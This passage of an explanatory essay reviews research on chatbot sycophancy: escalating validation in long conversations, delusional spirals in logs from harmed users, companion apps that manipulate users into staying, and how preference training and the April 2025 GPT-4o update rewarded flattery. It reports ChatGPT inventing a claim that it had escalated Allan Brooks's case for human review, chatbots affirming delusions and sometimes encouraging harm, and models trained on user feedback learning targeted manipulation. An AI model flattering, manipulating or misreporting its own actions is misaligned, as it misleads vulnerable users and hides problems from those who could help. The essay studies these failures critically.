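Evidence from chatbot users is limited. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression. She came to rely on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions, and felt increasingly uneasy doing these things alone. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports a correlation between dependence on chatbots and anxiety, but this may be because anxious students use chatbots more.

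OCD also complicates the case for advising users to pause and review a decision. Telling most users to check once more does little harm, but for someone whose illness consists partly of checking, "it might be worth making sure" could prompt another round of it. A chatbot can't tell from one question about a door handle whether the user has OCD. The twentieth such question in a week would be a strong clue, if the chatbot had access to the earlier ones.

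### What users complain about

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025. These users chose to discuss the subject, so their reports show what can happen but not how often. The researchers paraphrased every quotation to protect the users' identities.

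One user with anxiety described asking ChatGPT for data on illnesses, knowing it would make the worry worse. ChatGPT supplied the figures without question, and its offers of further help made things worse still. This complaint fits Zaboski and colleagues' concern about a source that answers every question. It isn't about playing down risks, since the figures could have been frightening.

Another user tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. A third had built a project relying on its praise, then lost all motivation after learning how readily it praised people. In both accounts, ChatGPT encouraged the user when they needed to hear about a flaw.

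Only one of the quoted complaints is about other people's objections. Its writer said that some users drift away from friends because ChatGPT tells them that their chosen path is right and that the people trying to help them are the problem. The writer was describing other users, not personal experience.

By a rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussion was favourable to sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% was critical. Many users said validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis.

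### When a worry really is small

Most worries are minor, and accurate reassurance about a low risk is good advice. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study pointed out that most consumers' health questions are not urgent, and that people in an obvious emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to open a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin lists low-stakes ways chatbots can help, such as explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment. Preparing questions makes the later check with a clinician more useful.

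Exaggerating risks also does harm. A person with a sore throat who goes to hospital on a chatbot's advice loses an evening and takes up a doctor's time. If this happens three times, she may ignore the fourth warning, which could be about a serious symptom such as trouble breathing.

Playing down a concern is a mistake when the evidence suggests the concern is serious. A chatbot can fairly say "This is very common" about a sore throat with a mild fever, but not about twelve hours of wheezing that an inhaler hasn't stopped. "You're overthinking it" may be kind and true when someone has spent three evenings choosing between two similar laptops.

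Other people's objections can also be wrong, such as a partner's claim that a woman is selfish for wanting a separate bank account. A chatbot can explain what is wrong with his argument, and she can judge that explanation for herself. If it only tells her "He just doesn't understand you", she has no reasoning to assess, and the chatbot could say the same about a friend whose objection was right.

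## Escalation over long conversations

A user can dismiss a single "no big deal", but the phrase stays in the conversation, and a chatbot produces each reply from everything written so far, including its own earlier replies. A small overstatement can therefore lead to a larger one later in a long conversation.

### How the loop works

The loop has four steps, which then repeat:

1. The user floats an idea, often tentatively.
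2. The reply affirms the idea and enlarges it, for instance by adding a motive or a consequence that the user hadn't mentioned.
3. The user returns with the enlarged version and now states it as her own view.
4. The chatbot produces its next reply from a conversation that contains both versions, so the next affirmation starts from a higher point.

Suppose the midnight user hasn't thought of resigning yet. She writes that her manager criticised her in front of colleagues, and the chatbot replies, "That sounds unfair." She concludes that it was unfair, and the chatbot adds that criticising people in public undermines them. In her third message she says that he is undermining her, and the chatbot tells her that working relationships rarely recover from that. She decides that she has no future there, and it agrees, adding that she would lose her self-respect if she stayed. When she asks in her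 fifth message whether she should resign, it replies, "You need to act tonight, before he does this again."

She supplied one fact in her first message and none afterwards. Over five replies, the chatbot's wording grew more certain, from "sounds" to "need", the stakes it described rose from one bad afternoon to her self-respect, and its advice went from proposing no action to proposing that she resign that night. If it had answered her first message with "You need to act tonight", she would probably have laughed. Each reply went only slightly further than what she had just written, and most of what she wrote came from the chatbot's previous reply.

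Advice should sometimes become stronger as a conversation goes on. If she had mentioned in her third message that the manager was also withholding two months' pay, a much firmer reply would have been right. To judge whether stronger advice is justified, she can scroll up and check what new information she has given the chatbot since its first, milder answer.

### Why five agreements can be worth no more than one

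Repeated agreement feels like growing evidence. One yes from the average model (*w* = 0.51 in the earlier formula) should raise a user's confidence that she is right from 50% to 66%. If she treats *n* yeses as separate opinions, the formula becomes:

chance that she is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*ⁿ)

Five yeses would then raise her confidence to 97%. But they all come from one chatbot that has heard one story, and its earlier yeses make later ones more likely. If the first yes made the other four certain, those four add no evidence and her confidence should stay at 66%.

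Careful reasoning may not protect users from this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who talks to a chatbot and updates her beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. She could still become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. The problem persisted when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and also when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

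A chatbot can mislead the midnight user with true statements by choosing which ones to make. It could tell her that public criticism damages morale and leave out that one bad meeting rarely ends a career. The simulation shows that a user doesn't have to be foolish to enter the loop, but it does not measure how often real people do.

### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

Most conversations in which Claude users handed over decisions stayed at about the same level, so ordinary samples contain few of the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases directly, using logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or from those people's families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify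 the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

These 19 people are not typical users. Many came from a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, journalists referred others, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. The study can therefore show how bad cases unfold but not how common they are. It also has no logs from unharmed users, so it can't show which features are found only in the harmful conversations.

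A language model applied 28 labels to the messages. The paper's introduction reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, while its chart, which averages across participants, shows more than 70%. Both figures are high, but the markers include summarising what the user said, which good listeners also do. Positive affirmation appeared in 65% of the chatbots' messages.

The label closest to escalation marks replies that give the user or their ideas grand significance. The model applied it to 37.5% of the chatbots' messages, but in a small check, people agreed with the model on only 4 of the 13 messages it had labelled this way, so the true share may be much lower.

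The researchers often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's remark, extend it, and add that it had grand implications. Similarly, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Claiming sentience goes further than returning the affection because it gives the user a new reason to take the relationship seriously.

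Some of these conversations started with ordinary questions. One participant first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

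The most serious cases involved suicide and violence. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. When users wrote about harming others, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases and discouraged them in about a sixth, although one passage in the paper gives the encouragement rate as 17%. Those rates come from 82 messages, and only two participants wrote more than four of them.

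Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

This is only a correlation, and the method makes it weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and a long conversation always has more messages left at that point than a short one. So the result mainly means that romance and claims of sentience appear in long conversations. These subjects may keep people talking, or people may need to talk for a long time before they reach them.

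### Who pushes whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of the 19 participants to test whether users drove the escalation and chatbots merely echoed them. If so, a chatbot's earlier messages would not help to predict what the user wrote next. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. In their statistical model, each message that does so makes later messages more likely to endorse a delusion, and this effect shrinks with each turn.

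A model in which chatbots influence users fitted the logs much better than one without that influence (p < 0.001). The table shows the estimated influence in each direction, in log-odds. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion, and an increase of 1.1 triples them.

| Influence | Strength before fading | Turns until half has faded | Average push across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
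| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly, but most of the effect is gone after two turns. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional replies on its later replies fades slowly, so it accumulates. On these estimates, an unbroken run of delusional replies builds up to about four times the effect of a single one, compared with only 1.3 times for an unbroken run of delusional messages from the user.

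In the midnight example, this would mean that the chatbot's own word "undermining" sustains the story more than anything the user types. Sycophancy towards the user would then be only part of the problem, because the chatbot also stays consistent with what it has already written. If the user started to doubt the story in her sixth message, the conversation would still contain five replies that support it.

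The evidence shows the order of messages, though, which doesn't prove that one caused another. A conversation about faster-than-light travel tends to stay on that subject, so one delusional reply is a good predictor of the next even without influencing it. The labelling model also saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one, so a delusional passage could have affected the labels of the messages after it. Both problems could exaggerate the chatbot's influence on itself. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would show whether that influence is real, but that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

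### What happens when a chatbot has a history with the user

Researchers can safely test the milder question of whether a chatbot agrees with someone more once it has a history with them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework to budgeting and health.

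The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole, rewritten so that any student might have asked about them. The forum had blamed the person telling the story in all ten. Each model answered with no history, with a student's chat history, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if another language model judged that it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

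| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

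Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* correctly reports that four of the five models became more agreeable. The students used only GPT-4.1 Mini, though the article gives the impression that they talked to all five.

Length alone does not explain these results. Two weeks of conversation barely changed the answers from Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, while a short profile of the same person changed them a great deal. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history. Still, long conversations written by ChatGPT and unrelated to any particular person raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

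The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish when given 38% of the students' histories, which the researchers had to exclude. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a chatbot can have a user's history without agreeing with them more.

The study varied the history and measured endorsement, so it supports a causal claim about how history affects endorsement. But it didn't test escalation on a single subject. The quarrels were new to the chatbot, most of the history was about other matters, and each model gave one answer of at most 75 words. The effect might be larger or smaller for someone who has spent two hours discussing the same manager.

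The midnight user might open a new conversation in the morning to get a fresh opinion. Given the memory result, that opinion won't be entirely fresh if the chatbot keeps a profile that describes her as someone with a toxic boss. She would do better to turn the memory off or ask her sister.

### The case of Allan Brooks

For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks also came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die.

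Brooks later told OpenAI's support staff that ChatGPT had urged him to contact the NSA (an American intelligence agency) and other government bodies about the weaknesses. It had also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. Contacting the authorities quickly would have been sensible if the weaknesses had been real, so Brooks could not have spotted the problem by examining the advice to hurry. He would have had to go back and question the false discovery behind it, which the conversation had treated as settled for weeks.

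ChatGPT's claims kept growing even after Brooks realised that it had been misleading him. He wrote that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter for internal review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT assured him that it was, and added that his distress had automatically triggered one alert and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked about progress, and it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

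ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether automatic alerts exist. Brooks had asked a sensible question, but he asked ChatGPT, the source he was trying to check, in the same conversation, and got more invented detail. The answer could also have stopped him from contacting a person, because it told him that people were already on their way.

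Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he protested, he received a general message about chatbots sometimes being wrong.

One extreme case can't show what usually happens, and this one isn't entirely independent of the study of 19 logs, because Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants. They also mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT caused dependency, delusions and suicide, but filing a lawsuit does not establish what caused the harm.

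### When a chatbot resists a goodbye

People often stop talking to a chatbot because they need to sleep, eat or get off a bus. These breaks are useful because they happen even when the user has no doubts. If the midnight user types "I should go to bed", she is about to get a pause she didn't plan, and by morning the claim that she has to act that night will no longer apply.

Some chatbots try to prevent such breaks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as real. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the app before the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's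 reply was emotionally manipulative.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of answers were manipulative. The rates were highest for PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) and lowest for Chai (13.5%), with Replika and Character.ai in between. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative answers in 200 attempts, so an app can offer company without pressuring people to stay. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other answers implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user with questions, or hinted at something worth staying for.

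To test whether this works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds, which is 82 seconds longer. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement partly reflects how little people did after a neutral farewell.

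People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. Among 250 people who replied after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the tease worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

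Users may not object to the tactic that best keeps them in a conversation. In a study where 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, clingy or controlling answers made readers more inclined to stop using the app than a neutral farewell did, while promising one more thing did not increase that inclination.

None of these experiments involved a decision, so the claim that resisting a goodbye makes it harder to pause and review one is an inference. An extra 80 seconds of small talk would hardly matter, but it would matter if the chatbot used that time to return to the resignation email, because she could send it in less than 80 seconds.

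De Freitas and colleagues excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their rates can't be applied to the chatbots that most people ask for advice. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a rubric for finding similar hooks in assistants' replies. It covers withheld information, unfinished threads that give the user a reason to return, guilt about the user's absence, and prompts such as "Try it and let me know!" The rubric can be used to count such hooks, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Kran and colleagues did test general chatbots, but only on single replies, so their results can't show what happens when someone tries to end a long conversation.

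An assistant could also remove the break without any emotional appeal. If the midnight user says she is going to bed and it replies, "Before you go, shall I tighten the email so it's ready to send?", the offer is helpful and easy to accept, but it turns a conversation that was about to end back towards sending the email. She has already chosen the kind of stopping point that break reminders try to create, so the chatbot only has to say good night.

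## Why chatbots learn to write this way

A chatbot's replies come from a language model that engineers train in stages, and each stage makes phrases like "you're right" or "send it tonight" more or less likely. The usual explanation for sycophancy is the stage in which companies train the model on people's approval. That explanation fits an April 2025 update to GPT-4o well, but studies of openly published models suggest that much of the behaviour appears before that stage.

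### From people's choices to a score

A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which is called pre-training. It then learns to imitate example answers to requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Training on human preferences usually comes next:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a paid rater or a user picks the better one.
2. A second model, the *preference model*, learns from many such choices to give any reply a score, *r*.
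3. The chatbot writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the preference model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that they will pick A 73% of the time. Training calculates the scores from people's choices, so if raters picked A 60% of the time, the model learns to score A about 0.4 points higher.

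The formula has no term for the raters' reasons. Some may have picked A because it was more accurate and others because it was nicer to hear, but either way their choice raises the same score.

### How worse advice can win

Suppose a reply's reward is its quality plus *w* times the user's approval, where *w* is the weight that training gives to approval. The midnight user asks whether to send her resignation email. In this invented example, "sleep on it" scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, while "send it now, you deserve this" scores 0.8 and 0.7.

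reward for "sleep on it" = 1.0 + 0.2*w*

reward for "send it now" = 0.8 + 0.7*w*

The second reply loses 0.2 points on quality and gains 0.5*w* on approval, so it scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.4, even though everyone involved agrees it is the worse advice.

Training can then turn a small lead in reward into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model earns reward for high scores but is penalised for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(*βr*), where *β* is the strength of the training and *r* is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the two replies, assuming that the model originally gave each one half the time.

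| Weight on approval (*w*) | Reward, "sleep on it" | Reward, "send it now" | Share of "send it now" after weak training (*β* = 1) | After strong training (*β* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 52% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 57% | 95% |

In the last row, "send it now" leads by 0.3 points, which means raters choose it 57% of the time. After strong training, the chatbot gives that answer 95% of the time. In the first row, strong training makes the better advice more common, so it isn't harmful in itself.

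Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual preference models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large pools, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

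Corrections scored higher than agreement more often than the reverse, and the effect of training on these scores depends on the question. The experiment tested agreement with false facts, not advice or urgent wording, where raters often have no correct answer to check against.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. Lambert quotes a similar suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). If they are right, the midnight user's anger at her manager makes her a worse judge of the replies to her question than a stranger would be.

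Training on approval probably favours some of the four kinds of wording more than others. Reassurance and minimisation are pleasant to read, so they are likely to be rated well. Urgency probably pleases a user who already wants to act and irritates one who is hesitating. Raters who judge one reply at a time could miss escalation, because each step may look reasonable next to the message before it.

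### Approval comes before the consequences

Users who click the thumbs-up button usually do so soon after reading the reply. When the midnight user clicks it, she knows how the advice made her feel, but she doesn't yet know that she has lost a bonus due in three weeks. A friend who gave her the same advice would eventually hear about the bonus and might advise the next person differently, but her thumbs-up stays in the training data unchanged.

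*RLHS* (2025) compares training on immediate ratings with training on ratings that take a simulated outcome into account. The model trained on immediate ratings satisfied people more at first, but the other model served their interests better and left them with less regret.

Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of rated conversations with Claude, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, across subjects. The share fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had taken up a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

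People seem to mark advice down once they realise it went wrong. This is partly true by definition, because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for. The comparison is also only a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply, and Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical. But users gave higher ratings when chatbots made decisions for them, and one would expect lower ratings if they disliked this.

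High ratings affect a chatbot only if training uses them, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply, for instance by asking what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such a reply from a smaller model instructed to give one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected replies using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. As the preference model had more replies to choose from, distorting replies should have become rarer among those selected if it discouraged them, and more common if it encouraged them.

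The preference model didn't favour replies that discourage users from pausing to review a decision as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them. Training on its scores alone would probably change the habit little.

The researchers used artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. The model that graded the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. In other cases, it labeled identical advice differently only because one version added something like "but you know best". The test therefore concerns whether a reply takes over the user's decision, and provides little evidence about particular phrases.

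### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what can happen when a company changes how much weight user approval has in training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

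The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this amounts to raising *w*.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It later wrote that the model had tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", as well as by flattering them. OpenAI gave no examples of the model urging impulsive actions and did not say how often it happened.

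Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported cases. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The user urgently needed a doctor, but ChatGPT reassured them: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
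|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI acted on the favourable numbers despite its testers' unease. The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between replies and how much they used the product. If training has taught a model to win approval, a trial that measures approval will make the model look better.

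The company watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. Lambert finds the signal's role plausible because a model trained on several rewards tends to improve most on whichever is easiest to raise, and pleasing a user is often easier than being right.

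### What OpenAI changed, and what replaced GPT-4o

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent review of them.

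OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Some paying users objected, saying they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and the company brought it back. OpenAI (2026) writes that this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies sound.

GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. The Decoder estimates that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. A newer model, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Findings about GPT-4o, including those from the career trial, therefore describe a model that ChatGPT no longer offers, although developers could still use it in their own products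 after it was withdrawn.

### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

The GPT-4o update shows that approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but not that sycophancy begins with approval. To find out where it begins, researchers need to test the same model after each stage of training, which outsiders can do only when developers publish the intermediate versions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three such models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image. The third test is the most relevant to advice because it includes the advice questions and Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues also used. The table gives its results, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

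| Model | After pre-training | After learning from example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Nearly all of the rise in sycophancy came when the models learned from example answers. Across all three tests, preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

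The first column is less certain than the others because a model that has only had pre-training doesn't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had to prompt it differently and discard incoherent replies. The test also counts a failure to give clear guidance as sycophantic, so a reply like "Send it tonight" would do well on that part. The scores therefore support a claim about validating users and accepting their views, but not about pressing them to act.

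In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 intermediate versions of 30 open models. They gave each version a short moral story, filled in a verdict as if the model had given it, and then had the user disagree. In one story, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user says this was acceptable. The model Hermes 3 then switched its verdict with a probability of 94%, compared with 12% after a neutral remark.

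Most of the models already gave way to users who disagreed with them before the later stages of training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a user's disagreement jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after developers added text containing instructions and answers. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until the model was trained on example answers. Later training raised the effect in some models and lowered it in others.

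Preference training still affected which questions a model gave way on. For one version of Tülu 3, the model's own preference-trained version predicted those questions far better than a related model that started from the same base. Two chatbots with the same average score could therefore behave differently when a user insists that resigning tonight is sensible.

Other results point back to the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's agreement with users more than doubled during that stage. Yang and colleagues found rises of only two to four points for the same model and stage, so the size of the measured increase depends heavily on the test.

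Human approval may have had little to do with that doubling. In preference training, OLMo 3 learns directly from pairs of replies, one to imitate and one to avoid, without a separate preference model. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), in most pairs a strong model wrote the reply to imitate and a weak model wrote the one to avoid. The researchers found very little sycophancy in these pairs, and removing 30,000 suspicious ones barely helped.

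*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that when a model was trained on pairs of neutral texts, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, how sycophantic it became depended on how much more sycophantic the strong model was than the weak one. A company could therefore pass on sycophancy even if no rater chose a flattering reply.

This also limits what we can learn about ChatGPT from the open models. So many of OLMo 3's preferences came from comparing models that its results are weak evidence about the effects of training on ratings from people who have just asked for advice. Both accounts can be true, since a model may become sycophantic from its example answers and a company may then make the sycophancy worse by rewarding thumbs-up ratings.

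### Advice columns and sales writing

Models may have picked up pressing language from particular kinds of writing in their training text. Sales pages tell readers to act now, and advice columnists often give a firm verdict based on one letter. This is a guess, because none of the studies of training stages traced a phrase such as "do this now" to either source.

Chatbots probably didn't learn to endorse users from advice columns. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, columnists and Reddit users endorsed the person asking less than half as often as the models did, so a chatbot that copied columnists faithfully would tell far more people that they were wrong. Chatbots may still have learned from columnists to sound confident.

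### Instructions from users and developers

A chatbot also writes action steps because people ask for them. Most of the Claude users who received scripts had asked for them, and Anthropic concludes that Claude complied when it could have turned the question back to them. A model that has learned to follow instructions will tend to answer a request for a resignation email with an email. If it first asked the user about her savings, she might reasonably complain that it hadn't done what she wanted.

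This evidence is observational, and the people who ask for steps may have already decided. Researchers could test the effect of the request by giving a chatbot the same dilemma with two endings, "what should I do?" and "what should I think about?", and counting the commands in the replies to each.

System prompts can have the same effect without the user's knowledge. The agent in the career trial, for example, pressed people to choose because it was scripted to do so. A company that wants an assistant to "end with a clear next step" could unintentionally create the same pressure.

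According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer said the GPT-4o update had also launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI says changing the prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm before the rollback, though it published no measurements.

Akbulut and colleagues' experiment gives firmer evidence that instructions matter. The same model used manipulative cues far more often when the researchers told it to, though that result isn't specific to urgency.

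### Commercial interest and intent

Companies that sell chatbots benefit when people enjoy using them, and agreeable replies are one way to make them enjoyable. The *Tech Brief*, by four former US government technology officials, lists this incentive among the reasons for the GPT-4o episode. It also notes that OpenAI had dissolved a safety team the year before, and that the *Financial Times* had reported cuts to the time spent on safety testing.

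*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that the incentive, if unchecked, can lead models trained on feedback from simulated users to develop harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. According to the paper, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things arose on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but there are only a handful of cases, and those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

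None of this shows that anyone wanted users to make hasty decisions. Lambert reports that many respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose. He disagrees, and blames mistakes in training and testing. People who train model behaviour at several companies told him about other priorities, such as which sensitive topics a model should discuss, and he says they aren't thinking about keeping users engaged at all. Longer conversations also cost OpenAI money.

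His sources work for the companies, so they may not be neutral. But OpenAI had already published rules instructing its models not to be sycophantic, which suggests that it didn't intend them to be.

A company's incentives can produce effects that its staff don't intend. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was harming some users. When a model is both loved and harmful, approval ratings mainly measure how much users like it, so a team that follows those ratings in good faith can release a model that gives worse advice.

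It is reasonable to hold OpenAI responsible for releasing the update after its testers had expressed doubts, and OpenAI itself called the release the wrong decision. This doesn't establish whether anyone there understood the risk beforehand. Georgetown Law asks what the company's internal research and messages contained about sycophancy before 25 April, which can't be determined from ratings and benchmark scores.

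## How to tell pressing advice from rightly urgent advice

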